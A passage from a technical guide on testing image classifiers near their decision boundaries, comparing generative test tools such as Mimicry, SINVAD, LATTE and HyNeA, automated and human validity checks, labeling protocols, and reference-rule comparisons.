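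The separate weights give the search more control than a single blend. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers tend to control overall shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last mostly control colour. With a weight of 0.3 in the first three layers and 0.9 in the rest, the new image takes most of its shape from the 6 and most of its finer detail from the 5.

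The images that Mimicry rejects in the first step are worth keeping. If StyleGAN is set to generate a 5 and the classifier predicts another digit, either the classifier is wrong or the image is bad, and a person can usually tell which.

The target class can also change during the search if another class becomes closer. Weißl and colleagues allow this because it helps the search escape dead ends. A tester who wants to know where the classifier switches from 5 to 6 should keep the target fixed at 6, because otherwise the search may end at the boundary between 5 and 3.

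### Measuring closeness to a tie

Mimicry's main objective compares the probability of the starting class, p₁, with that of the rival, p₂:

balance = |p₁ − p₂| ÷ (p₁ + p₂).

If the classifier gives "5" a probability of 0.48, "6" 0.45 and a third class the remaining 0.07, the balance is 0.03 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.032. A perfect tie scores 0, so the search has to minimise the balance. Weißl and colleagues describe the balance as higher for more similar probabilities, but their formula gives the opposite and takes precedence over the description.

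To evaluate the finished images, they use a different measure, the distance between the probabilities and an ideal tie of 0.5, 0.5 and 0:

√((0.48 − 0.5)² + (0.45 − 0.5)² + (0.07 − 0)²) = √0.0078 ≈ 0.088.

An image can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, one image from the first section gets 0.2 for "5", 0.2 for "6" and 0.075 for each of the other eight digits. Its balance is 0, which is perfect, but its distance from the ideal tie is about 0.47. A tester who uses the balance should therefore also check that the two classes together have most of the probability.

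Both measures show how close the classifier's output probabilities are to each other, not how far the input is from the boundary. Probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45 give a margin of ln(0.48 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.065. If the margin falls by 0.5 with each step along a path, the learned boundary is about an eighth of a step away. If it falls by only 0.01 per step, the boundary is more than six steps away, even though the probabilities are the same. To locate the boundary in the images, the tester has to shift the weights until the label changes and then bisect.

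The novelty objective rewards a set of weights for differing from those in the parent population. It compares the weights rather than the images, so two sets can count as different even when their images look alike. On CIFAR-10, it also pushed the weights towards 0 and 1, so each layer came almost entirely from one source image or the other. The classifier may score two classes equally for such an image without the image looking halfway between its two sources to a person.

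### How well Mimicry worked and what it cost

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD on five image sets and with DeepJanus on the three for which DeepJanus has a suitable input description. All the classifiers had the same network design. Each tool searched for ten boundary inputs per class, using at most 15,000 predictions for each input. From ImageNet, the researchers used only ten classes, all fish or birds.

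Besides the distance to a tie, they report an escape ratio, which is the share of generated inputs for which the starting class is no longer among the classifier's top two. An input that started as a 5 and ended as a tie between 3 and 8 has escaped, and it is no use for testing the boundary of the 5s. (The success rate that Kang and colleagues call a "class escape rate" is a different measure.)

| Images | Escape ratio: Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus | Seconds per 15,000 iterations: Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
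|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 79 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 77 | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 78 | 3.5 | 105 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | – | 81 | 4.9 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | – | 413 | 7.8 | – |

Mimicry's images were also closer to a tie on every image set. The difference was statistically significant in all eight comparisons except the one with SINVAD on MNIST (p = 0.283).

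The distance measure favours Mimicry, because Mimicry's search minimises nearly the same quantity. SINVAD minimises the change in latent space, and DeepJanus stops rewarding small margins once a pair straddles the boundary. SINVAD also makes smaller changes when it is not progressing, and eventually stops. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it stopped after the smallest possible number of predictions, so its high escape ratios there come from searches that ended early. The result is still useful to testers who want to use the tools as they are, because on colour photographs Mimicry stayed at the intended boundary and SINVAD often did not.

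On digits, the case for Mimicry is weaker. Mimicry and SINVAD hardly differed in distance or escape ratio, but Mimicry took about 24 times as long. At these speeds, 100 digits would take Mimicry about 2.2 hours and SINVAD less than six minutes. The best reason to use Mimicry despite the extra time is that people recognised its digits more often. For 100 ImageNet images, Mimicry would need about 11.5 hours, because the StyleGAN for larger photographs is much larger.

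### Making the images more typical

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to get more valid images from Mimicry's StyleGANs by latent truncation, which moves each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1, the vector does not change. If one number in the vector is 3 and its average is 1, ψ = 0.6 changes the 3 to 2.2. Lower values of ψ give more typical images but less variety.

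They used truncation in two kinds of search, style mixing and first flip. In style mixing, which searches for the boundary directly, the program truncates the seed, blends in selected layers from a rival class and bisects the blending weight to find the smallest one that changes the prediction. In first flip, it lowers the truncation parameter ψ step by step until the predicted class changes. First flip accepts any change of label, but the last two images still lie on opposite sides of the learned boundary.

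For each setting, the researchers collected 25 images whose predicted class had changed. Two assessors, who didn't know how the images had been made or what the classifier predicted, judged whether each was still a valid example of its original class. If it was, the prediction had changed too early on that path.

| Setting | MNIST: valid images out of 25 (seeds tried) | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
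| Mixing, no truncation | 11 (504) | 23 (431) | 13 (275) |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 (455) | 24 (392) | 17 (158) |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17 (448) | 25 (526) | 16 (118) |
| Mixing, adaptive ψ | 15 (161) | 22 (169) | 13 (255) |
| First flip | 19 (499) | 25 (93) | 16 (266) |

Moderate truncation clearly helped on digits, where the number of valid images rose from 11 to 20. With only 25 images per setting, most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The adaptive setting lowers ψ only as far as a seed needs to pass an initial check of the classifier's confidence. It keeps seeds near the boundary that would otherwise fail this check, which is probably why it needed so few seeds on digits and clothing, although it had no such advantage on CIFAR-10.

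Merabishvili and colleagues also report "fault rates" between about 2% and 27%. Each rate is the number of valid images divided by the number of seeds tried, so it measures how productive the search was, not how often the classifier fails. The researchers recommend style mixing in one place and first flip in another. In their results, first flip was far more productive on clothing images, but neither search was consistently better.

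Truncation has a drawback for boundary testing, because it makes unusual 5s more typical, and those may be the ones the classifier handles worst. In first flip, the tester should also check which average the generator uses. A 5 that moves towards the average 5 should remain a 5, but if the average covers all ten digits, it may gradually stop being a 5.

Chen, Weissl and Stocco's feature-aware generator, also from 2026, offers finer control by changing individual latent features and recording which ones affect the classifier's output. Changing features relevant to the class can reveal the boundary, and changing irrelevant ones tests robustness.

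### Many directions from one seed

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a tool that avoids the slow optimisation. LATTE encodes a seed image, along with many images from other classes that serve as anchors. It moves the seed's latent vector a fixed fraction of the way towards each anchor (0.3 by default). To keep the image plausible, it then replaces each part of the vector with the nearest code from a fixed set learned by the autoencoder, and decodes the result.

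LATTE searches for any change of prediction rather than for the boundary itself, where two classes tie. It counts an image as a failure if the classifier's prediction for it differs from the prediction for the seed, though Duan and colleagues acknowledge that such a change isn't necessarily an error.

They gave each tool the same 100 correctly classified seeds and a budget of 10,000 images per seed.

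| Classifier | Measure | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | Changed predictions | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| LeNet-5, digits | Seconds | 11.4 | 39.4 | 8.4 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Changed predictions | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Seconds | 72.3 | 198.4 | 51.3 |

The ranking is clear, but Duan and colleagues leave it unclear whether these counts are totals or averages per seed. LATTE changed about 0.3% of the LeNet-5 predictions if they are totals, or about 29% if they are averages. In a separate experiment with apparently the same settings, they report more than 4,300 changed predictions for LeNet-5 instead of 2,875.

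Counting changed predictions also puts Mimicry at a disadvantage. Mimicry's ideal result is an image at a perfect tie, but under this measure a tiny difference in probability decides whether that image counts as a failure.

The researchers used another network to measure how far each image had drifted from its seed, rather than having people check the labels. On digits, the average drift was 0.11 for LATTE, 0.13 for SINVAD and 0.16 for Mimicry. A small drift, like a small pixel distance, doesn't guarantee that the label is still correct.

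A second experiment counted an image as a failure if two classifiers disagreed on it. LATTE found 2,756 failures among 10,000 generated digits, compared with 264 for SINVAD. The classifiers were 99.04% and 98.67% accurate on ordinary test images, so their disagreement on more than a quarter of LATTE's images is striking. Many of these images may lie between the two learned boundaries, but others may not be recognisable digits.

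LATTE is still useful for boundary testing. Each pair of seed and anchor defines a path, and when the label changes along it, the tester can bisect the path to locate the change. The fixed codes limit the precision because the image changes in small jumps instead of continuously.

### Steering a diffusion model

Mimicry's approach becomes expensive with a diffusion model, because it needs thousands of images per search and each takes many steps to generate. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, reduce the number of images by following gradients. Their tool, HyNeA, leaves the diffusion model unchanged and attaches a second, adjustable network to it. For every test, it generates an image from noise, passes it to the classifier and calculates

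loss = pixel distance from the original image + cross-entropy towards a chosen wrong class.

Cross-entropy is a standard training measure that falls as the probability of the chosen class rises. HyNeA works backwards through the classifier and all the denoising steps to calculate how the added network should change. It then adjusts that network slightly and generates the image again, repeating the process until the prediction changes.

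HyNeA searches for an image that the classifier assigns to a particular wrong class but people still give its original label, rather than for one on which two classes score equally. The tester can still keep the last image before the prediction changes and the first one after it as a boundary pair. How similar the two images are depends on the size of the adjustments between them.

The researchers tested three ImageNet classifiers, with ten classes and ten images per class.

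| Tool | Images with a changed prediction | Mean classifier evaluations per image | Mean seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 17 to 25 | 64 to 98 |
| Mimicry | 82% to 95% | about 2,500 | 109 to 121 |

HyNeA needed about a hundredth as many evaluations but took more than half as long, because gradients through a diffusion model are slow to compute. Weissl and colleagues estimate that Mimicry would take about 19 minutes per image if it used the same diffusion model.

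The HyNeA study replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's to make the comparison fair. Mimicry no longer looked for a tie, so these results don't measure its own boundary search. The two studies also calculate the escape ratio differently. The Mimicry study checks whether the starting class is among the new image's top two classes, while the HyNeA study checks whether the new prediction is among the original image's top two. If the original image's top two classes are "5" then "6", and the new image's are "3" then "5", the new image has escaped by the HyNeA study's definition but not by the Mimicry study's. Mimicry's escape ratios of 0.12 to 0.52 in the HyNeA study therefore don't contradict its 0.07 on ImageNet in the Mimicry study.

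Twenty people rated images from the two tools and from a second diffusion-based generator. They still saw the original class in 79% of HyNeA's images and 29% of Mimicry's. The higher figure is better for finding clear errors but not clearly better for boundary testing, because only about half the observers should see the original class in an image exactly on the reference boundary.

HyNeA also worked on data for which Mimicry is unsuitable. On portraits with yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing a hat", HyNeA changed the intended prediction every time. Mimicry did so in only 1% of cases, because it had no second-choice class to use as a clear target. The researchers left Mimicry out of the street-scene tests because they had no suitable StyleGAN.

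### Choosing a generator

The type of data usually narrows the choice first.

| Data | Reasonable first choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Digits and other simple shapes | SINVAD, or DeepJanus if a good input description exists | Both take a few seconds per input, and SINVAD's digits are about as close to a tie as Mimicry's |
| Small colour photographs | Mimicry | It stays at the intended boundary, where SINVAD often does not |
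| Detailed photographs | HyNeA, or Mimicry with a large StyleGAN | Diffusion images keep more detail, but HyNeA needs the classifier's gradients |
| Yes-or-no attributes and street scenes | HyNeA | Mimicry has no clear target class or no suitable generator |

The methods also differ in how much access to the classifier they need. SINVAD's formula and LATTE need only predicted labels, so they can test a classifier behind a web service that returns nothing else. Mimicry needs the probabilities of all the classes, and HyNeA needs the network's weights.

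Mimicry uses StyleGANs that were either trained on the classifier's own training images or already available. An outside tester may have neither the training images nor a suitable StyleGAN, and would then have to collect similar images or use an input description like the one in DeepJanus.

The computing budget has to cover training the generator as well as the search. Published run times exclude training, which can take more computation than the search. Kang and colleagues could not retrain their largest autoencoder, which needs up to 99 GB of graphics memory. If the tester already has a generator and wants many tests quickly, LATTE needs the least computation to find paths along which the label changes, and bisection can then locate the points where those paths cross the boundary. Mimicry's slower search is easier to justify for a small number of tests between two particular classes.

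All these experiments used images. Kang and colleagues note that autoencoders can also model text, but that is not evidence that searching the latent space finds useful boundary cases in text.

With any generator, the tester should inspect some of its unmodified images before searching, because the classifier may react to flaws the generator introduced. To measure a displacement, the tester also needs more images than the one at which the search stopped. With Mimicry, for example, the tester can fix "6" as the target and change the layer weights in small steps, from those of the original 5, through those of the boundary input, to those of the 6. This gives a numbered series of images like the hand-drawn one, and people can judge which are still digits and where the 5 becomes a 6.

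## Checking that generated tests are valid and how people label them

A test generator usually reports a failure when the classifier's prediction differs from the seed's label. Before counting the failure as an error, the tester has to check whether the generated image is in the validity domain and, if so, what its correct label is.

An image can pass the first check and still have the wrong label. On the path that closes the gap in a 5, image 14 is clearly a digit, but most people read it as a 6, so a classifier that predicts "6" is right. The tester has to check label preservation separately, by finding out whether people give the generated image the same label as its seed.

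If the seed is a 5, a generator would report a failure in every row of this table, but only two rows contain an error.

| What people see | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A 5 | "6" | Error |
| A 6 | "6" | Correct |
| A 6 | "3" | Error, but the right answer was "6", not "5" |
| Some see a 5, others a 6 | "6" | Acceptable, because the image is inside the band |
| No digit | "6" | No verdict |

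In their 2022 study of invalid inputs, Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one that someone who knows the domain can confidently label. Taken literally, this would exclude a digit halfway between 5 and 6, because nobody is confident about it. Their survey counted an image as valid if people chose any digit for it instead of "not a handwritten digit", a looser test that suits boundary testing better. Validity also differs from realism, since an edited picture of a dog may look unrealistic and still obviously show a dog.

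### How automated validators work

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs to do it. Riccio and Tonella tested two of them, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images, then use it to compress and reconstruct each test image. The autoencoder reconstructs an image badly if it is unlike the training images, so both programs reject images whose reconstructions are too poor.

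The validators set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors of the training images, and the tester sets the threshold by choosing a false-alarm rate. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, which rejects about one ordinary image in 10,000.

DAIV also needs a set of images that clearly don't belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella used images of clothing for the digit task, CIFAR-10 photographs for house numbers and celebrity faces for ImageNet. DAIV tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates these images from ordinary ones. Its autoencoder produces an average and a spread for each pixel, and the score uses both.

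Neither validator checks the label. If a test generator turns a 5 into a clear 6, the new image should be as easy to reconstruct as any other 6, so both validators would accept it.

### The 2022 validity study

Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus and four other test generators. Two of these, DLFuzz and DeepXplore, change pixels directly, and the other two, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, change the internal values of a generative model. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images from 5s in MNIST and another 100 from 5s in SVHN, a set of house-number images. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 from ImageNet's "pizza" class.

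Two of the 220 recruited crowdworkers judged each image. For digits, the options were the ten classes plus either "not a handwritten digit" or "not a house number". For ImageNet, people chose among "pizza", the classifier's prediction, another object and no object. The table's last two columns cover only images on which both people agreed about validity, and the last column is the share of valid images that kept the seed's label.

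| Images | Generator | Valid: DAIV | Valid: SelfOracle | Valid: people | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
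| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

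On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and matched people's verdicts 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But a validator that accepted every image would have matched 88% of the time, averaged in the same way, because people also accepted most of the images.

The validators' rejections were mostly wrong. Among the images on which the two assessors agreed, people considered 216 of the 256 that DAIV rejected valid, and 107 of the 136 that SelfOracle rejected. Both validators accepted all 25 of the MNIST and ImageNet images that people rejected.

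Riccio and Tonella trace many of the disagreements to details that people ignore. MNIST digits have a completely black background, and the pixel-changing tools often leave faint noise there. People can still read the digit, but the noise makes the image harder for the autoencoder to reconstruct. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people accepted, while SelfOracle rejected none. Some of DeepXplore's brightness changes made digits unreadable by turning them almost completely white or black. The validators may have accepted these because a nearly uniform image is easy to reconstruct.

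On ImageNet, the autoencoders had learned so many different textures and edges that they could reconstruct almost any image, including SINVAD images that people saw as an incoherent patchwork. DAIV's autoencoder could also reconstruct many of the celebrity faces, so its threshold hardly separated the two sets.

Labels were a bigger problem than validity for house numbers. People judged 90% of SINVAD's generated house numbers valid, but only 9% of the valid ones were still 5s; one looked like a 1. So most of the failures SINVAD reported on this set were not failures to recognise a 5.

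DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers needs a different explanation, because DLFuzz changes images only slightly. House-number photographs are small and often unclear, so people may have misread many of the originals too. Apart from one easy attention check per survey, the assessors saw no unedited images, so the results don't separate the generator's effect from the difficulty of the photographs.

The study also discarded images if the two people disagreed about whether they belonged to the domain. That removed 24% to 32% of each tool's house-number images and half of SINVAD's 20 ImageNet images. Both people accepted 6 of the 20 and both rejected 4. The table therefore gives a validity of 60%, which is the share of the remaining 10 images that both people accepted, but they accepted only 30% of all 20. The discarded images are worth keeping for boundary testing because they may show where the edge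 of the validity domain lies.

### Do validators reject genuine in-between cases?

These validators learn from ordinary images, so they may reject a genuine case between two classes merely because it is rare. A low false-alarm rate doesn't rule this out. If one training digit in 10,000 lies between a 5 and a 6, SelfOracle could reject every such digit and still meet its target false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

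The MNIST results are evidence against the objection, but not conclusive. DAIV accepted 97% of SINVAD's digits and SelfOracle accepted all of them, even though people no longer saw a 5 in 42% of the valid ones. Many of these digits had evidently reached or passed the reference boundary. However, SINVAD generates its digits with a variational autoencoder trained on the same images, so another variational autoencoder should reconstruct them easily. DeepJanus is a fairer test because it redraws the digits' outlines instead. The validators accepted its digits at the same rates, but people still read 93% of them as 5s, so few can have looked like a cross between two digits.

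DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers were unusual in another way, because the autoencoders had been trained on colour photographs. DAIV rejected all of them and SelfOracle rejected 99%, but people accepted 61%. The validators evidently do reject valid images for being unusual, but in this study the images were unusual in their colour or background, rather than in mixing two classes.

A tester can check a validator by running it on a path that people have already judged. If it accepts images 0 to 9 and 14 to 20 but rejects images 10 to 13, it is removing the reference band, and the tester shouldn't use it as a filter. Even a validator that passes this check is better for sorting images than for deleting them. The tester can have people judge a random sample of the rejected images to estimate how many valid tests the filter would have removed.

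### What people saw in Mimicry's boundary images

Weißl and colleagues asked people to label images for which their classifier gave nearly tied class scores. For each image set, they chose ten images at random from each generator and recruited 30 people, of whom about 20 passed the attention check. Participants first looked at ordinary examples of the classes, then ticked every class they recognised in each generated image, or "not applicable" if they recognised none.

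The table shows the results for Mimicry. "Original" is the class of the starting image, and "target" is the rival class that Mimicry mixed in. The last column is 1 minus the sum of the original and target scores, which gives the share of "neither" answers if people seldom ticked more than one class.

| Images | Valid | Original | Target | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.965 | 0.460 | 0.422 | 0.118 |
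| FashionMNIST | 0.944 | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.303 |
| SVHN | 0.865 | 0.240 | 0.325 | 0.435 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.803 | 0.470 | 0.089 | 0.441 |
| ImageNet | 0.711 | 0.188 | 0.064 | 0.748 |

Mimicry had the highest validity on every dataset, but on ImageNet it only narrowly beat SINVAD, 0.711 to 0.707. Weißl and colleagues mention that DeepJanus preserved labels better than Mimicry on house numbers, but in their table DeepJanus's lead is larger on MNIST, at 0.690 to 0.460.

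These scores give some indication of where people would place the boundary, although Weißl and colleagues don't use them to locate it. If the learned boundary matched people's, people should choose the original and the target about equally often for images at a tie. They nearly did on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 about 84% of the answers that named either class named the original. This suggests that people would place the CIFAR-10 boundary closer to the target, and that the classifier switches too early on these paths.

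The "neither" answers weaken that conclusion. They made up about 44% of answers on CIFAR-10, with roughly 20% for no class at all and 24% for a third class. When Mimicry mixes a car with a truck, the result may be a shapeless object with a few traces of the car. People who name a class will then tend to say "car", but they might not start to see a truck at any point on the path. Such a path leaves the validity domain, so there is no displacement to measure. On ImageNet, where about three-quarters of the answers were "neither", the scores give almost no evidence of where people would put the boundary. Some of the third-class answers there may also come from confusion between similar animals, since three of the ten classes were sharks.

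Average scores can also be balanced when none of the images is ambiguous. If everyone read five digits as the original and the other five as the target, both scores would be 0.5. With only ten images per set, this could account for much of the balance on MNIST.

The scores also depend on the generator. With the same digit classifier, among answers that named one of the two classes, 88% named the original class for DeepJanus's images, compared with 52% for Mimicry's. This may be partly because DeepJanus's images were further from a tie. To show that a classifier switches too early, a tester needs people's answers along the whole path, not only at the classifier's tie.

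### Later human studies

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, didn't use automated validators because these tools don't check labels. They had 364 people judge images from three kinds of generative model, again with two people per image and an option to mark an image as invalid. The table gives their counts for the larger of two search step sizes. GAN stands for generative adversarial network, the family that includes StyleGAN.

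| Images | Generative model | Misclassified | Valid | Valid, with the seed's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Variational autoencoder | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion model | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | Variational autoencoder | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| SVHN | Diffusion model | 95 | 22 | 4 |

People confirmed only 90 of the 282 reported failures on digits and 27 of the 244 on house numbers. The diffusion model had the most reported failures on house numbers but the fewest confirmed errors. With the smaller step size, it produced only 66 misclassified house numbers, but people confirmed 15 of them. A smaller step size can therefore find more real errors while producing fewer reported failures.

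The wording of the question also affects the results. Merabishvili and colleagues asked only whether each image was a valid example of its source class, so a "no" could mean that the image was a scribble or that it was a clear example of another digit. The tester can't tell how many of the 14 MNIST images that got a "no" without truncation had become another digit.

Weissl and colleagues also named the class in their question but offered "unsure" as a third answer. People chose it for 2.5% of HyNeA's images and 7.5% of Mimicry's. Agreement between raters was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

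They also asked people to rate realism and compared the ratings with FID, a standard measure of how much one set of images differs from another. Across learning rates, the two had a rank correlation of 0.82, so FID could help a tester choose a generator's settings. But it can't identify individual invalid images, because it gives one score to a whole set. It also doesn't measure whether a realistic 6 began as a 5.

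In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) train an automated validator on people's judgments of whether images are valid. The validator combines several measures of how an altered image differs from its original. It uses active learning, in which the program chooses the images that people should label next. Its average accuracy was at least 12.9% better than the baselines'. This approach suits boundary testing better than reconstruction error alone, because people can label in-between cases as valid and the validator can learn from those labels. Testers still need to check the class separately.

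### Language models as judges

Weißl and colleagues suggest using language models to help people judge complicated photographs. Recent studies of models that judge images, or answers about images, have encouraging results for ordinary cases but provide little evidence about boundary cases.

*GenOlympiad* (2026) compares a model's pass-or-fail verdicts on generated images with the majority verdict of three people. The model and the majority agreed on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). On 117 questions that required evidence, agreement was 68.4% when the model answered directly and 91.5% when it had to base its answer on evidence.

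Three models agreed with each other more than 96% of the time. If each matched people 95.3% of the time and their mistakes were independent, any two would agree only about 91% of the time. The models therefore probably make many of the same mistakes, so a second model is a poor substitute for more people.

*SciGen-Verifier* (2026) reports similar accuracy, about 95%, for judges in a study of scientific image generation. But the judges were compared with experts only on cases where all three experts agreed. This excludes the disputed cases, which a boundary tester most needs to judge. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), a model's scores for 500 generated images had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's scores. Agreement was weaker when the exact shape of written characters mattered, as it does for a nearly closed 5.

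A tester who uses a model judge should report the direction of its errors as well as its accuracy. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes two judges used to detect a particular fault in answers about images. People found the fault in 24.6% of the answers, while the judges flagged 39.0% and 49.0%. Both judges flagged about 96% of the answers that had the fault, but only 60% and 48% of the answers they flagged had it.

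If the tester knows these rates from a sample that people have labeled, the total can be corrected:

true rate = reported rate × share of reports that are correct ÷ share of real cases caught.

For the first judge, this gives 0.390 × 0.604 ÷ 0.957 ≈ 0.246. The correction works for new images only if the judge makes mistakes on them at the same rates as on the labeled sample. Error rates measured on ordinary digits won't be right for boundary images, so the labeled sample must include images that people disagree about.

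### A labeling protocol

These studies suggest the following procedure for the path from 5 to 6, and it needs little change for other images.

1. Draw a random sample of the generated images, including some that an automated validator rejected. Add controls, which should be unedited test images and images that the generator made before any search. If people misread the unedited images, the original data are hard to read. If they misread only the generator's images, the generator is at fault.
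2. Ask which digit the image shows and offer all ten digits and "none of these". Require one best answer, then let people add a second digit if they also see one. This avoids the double counting that can happen when people tick several classes at once.
3. Hide the classifier's prediction, the seed's label and the name of the generator. Show the images in random order, so that people don't see a 5 gradually turning into a 6.
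4. Include a few attention checks with obvious answers, and decide in advance how many mistakes will exclude a person. Recruit extra people, since Weißl and colleagues lost about a third of theirs this way.
5. Get at least ten answers per image.
6. Keep every answer, including those for images on which people disagree, and publish the counts for each image.

Fewer than ten people per image are not enough, although the 2022 study had two and DeepJanus's first evaluation had one. The table shows why by giving the chance that an image gets the label "5" when half of all people read it as a 5 and when 90% do.

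| People asked | Rule for the label "5" | Image that divides people evenly | Image that 90% read as a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That person reads a 5 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | Both read a 5 | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | At least 4 read a 5 | 19% | 92% |
| 10 | At least 8 read a 5 | 5% | 93% |

If two people label each image, a quarter of the images that people label "5" and "6" equally often would count as clear 5s, and the tester would wrongly count a prediction of "6" as an error. Ten people are enough to separate clear images from doubtful ones, but fitting a psychometric curve to find the reference boundary may take more.

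The tester should report agreement as a kappa value as well as a percentage, because a high percentage can be mostly due to chance. Suppose two people each call 90% of the images valid. If they chose those images at random, they would still agree on about 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of all the images. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which means they reached half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

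The tester should measure agreement separately for the controls and the boundary images. People should be expected to disagree about a digit halfway between 5 and 6, so a low kappa on the boundary images is no reason to discard their answers if they agreed on the controls. If they disagreed on the controls too, the tester should fix the images or the instructions before using any of the labels.

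## Comparing the boundary with a computable rule or expert labels

If a calculation or an expert can give the correct class of any input, the tester doesn't need a panel of people to label the inputs. The tester can choose inputs on both sides of the reference boundary, run the classifier on them and count how often its output differs from the correct class.

### Two boundaries to sample around

In a simple example, the valid inputs form a square, 10 units on each side. The rule assigns the left half to class A and the right half to class B, except for a disc of radius 0.5 in the upper left, which also belongs to B. The classifier under test switches from A to B 5.2 units from the left edge instead of 5. It also assigns the upper-left disc to A, along with a disc of the same size in the lower right.

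| Mistake | Share of the square | Do tests near the learned boundary find it? | Do tests near the reference boundary find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing line at 5.2 instead of 5 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Disc missing from the upper left | 0.8% | No | Yes |
| Extra disc in the lower right | 0.8% | Yes | No |

The distance searches described earlier all follow the classifier's output. They cannot find the missing disc because the classifier outputs "A" everywhere around it. Testing near the reference boundary easily finds the missing disc but misses the extra disc in the lower right, where the correct class is B throughout. A tester who can label every input should therefore sample around both boundaries.

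The share of errors depends on how close to the boundary the tester samples. The classifier mislabels half the inputs within 0.1 of the line at 5 and 10% of those within 1 unit. Over the whole square, the misplaced line causes errors on only 2% of inputs. An error rate from such a test is hard to interpret without the sampling distance.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found digit classifiers that miss a change of class in this way. They altered handwritten digits slightly, trying to make people read a different digit, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed too. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if its correct label changes but the prediction doesn't, and they call ordinary adversarial examples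 sensitivity-based.

One of the networks had a formal proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter its correct prediction. Within that limit, edits made by a program changed how people labelled 37% of the images, and edits made by hand changed 88%. The network agreed with people on 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. These figures are close to the shares of images whose label had not changed (63% and 12%), so the network's predictions apparently matched almost none of the new labels. The proof correctly ruled out a nearby learned boundary for the images it covered, but the reference boundary was within the same limit for many images.

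### When one rotated block changes the class

A mechanical metamaterial is a structure whose behaviour depends mainly on how its parts fit together. In *Machine Learning of Implicit Combinatorial Rules in Mechanical Metamaterials*, van Mastrigt, Dijkstra and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify designs made of 25 blocks in a 5 by 5 cell. Each block can point in any of four directions, so there are 4²⁵ (about 10¹⁵) possible designs. Repeating the cell in an n by n grid produces a larger sheet.

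Some sheets have zero modes, which are ways of deforming that cost no energy. The number of zero modes in an n by n sheet is

M(n) = an + b.

The researchers set two tasks. In the strip task, a design is "compatible" if a is above 0, which means larger sheets have more zero modes. In the extra-mode task, it is compatible if b is above 1. A matrix calculation gives the correct class for both tasks. For the strip task, the researchers also worked out a set of rules, which matched the calculation on a million random 5 by 5 designs. They could not find the rules for the extra-mode task, but the tester doesn't need them because the calculation can label every design.

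Rotating a single block can make a compatible design incompatible. The reference boundary therefore runs between designs that differ by one rotation.

On about 150,000 random test designs for the strip task, the best network correctly classified 685 of the 686 compatible designs and misclassified 29 incompatible ones as compatible. Its accuracy was 99.98%, but a network that always output "incompatible" would score 99.5%.

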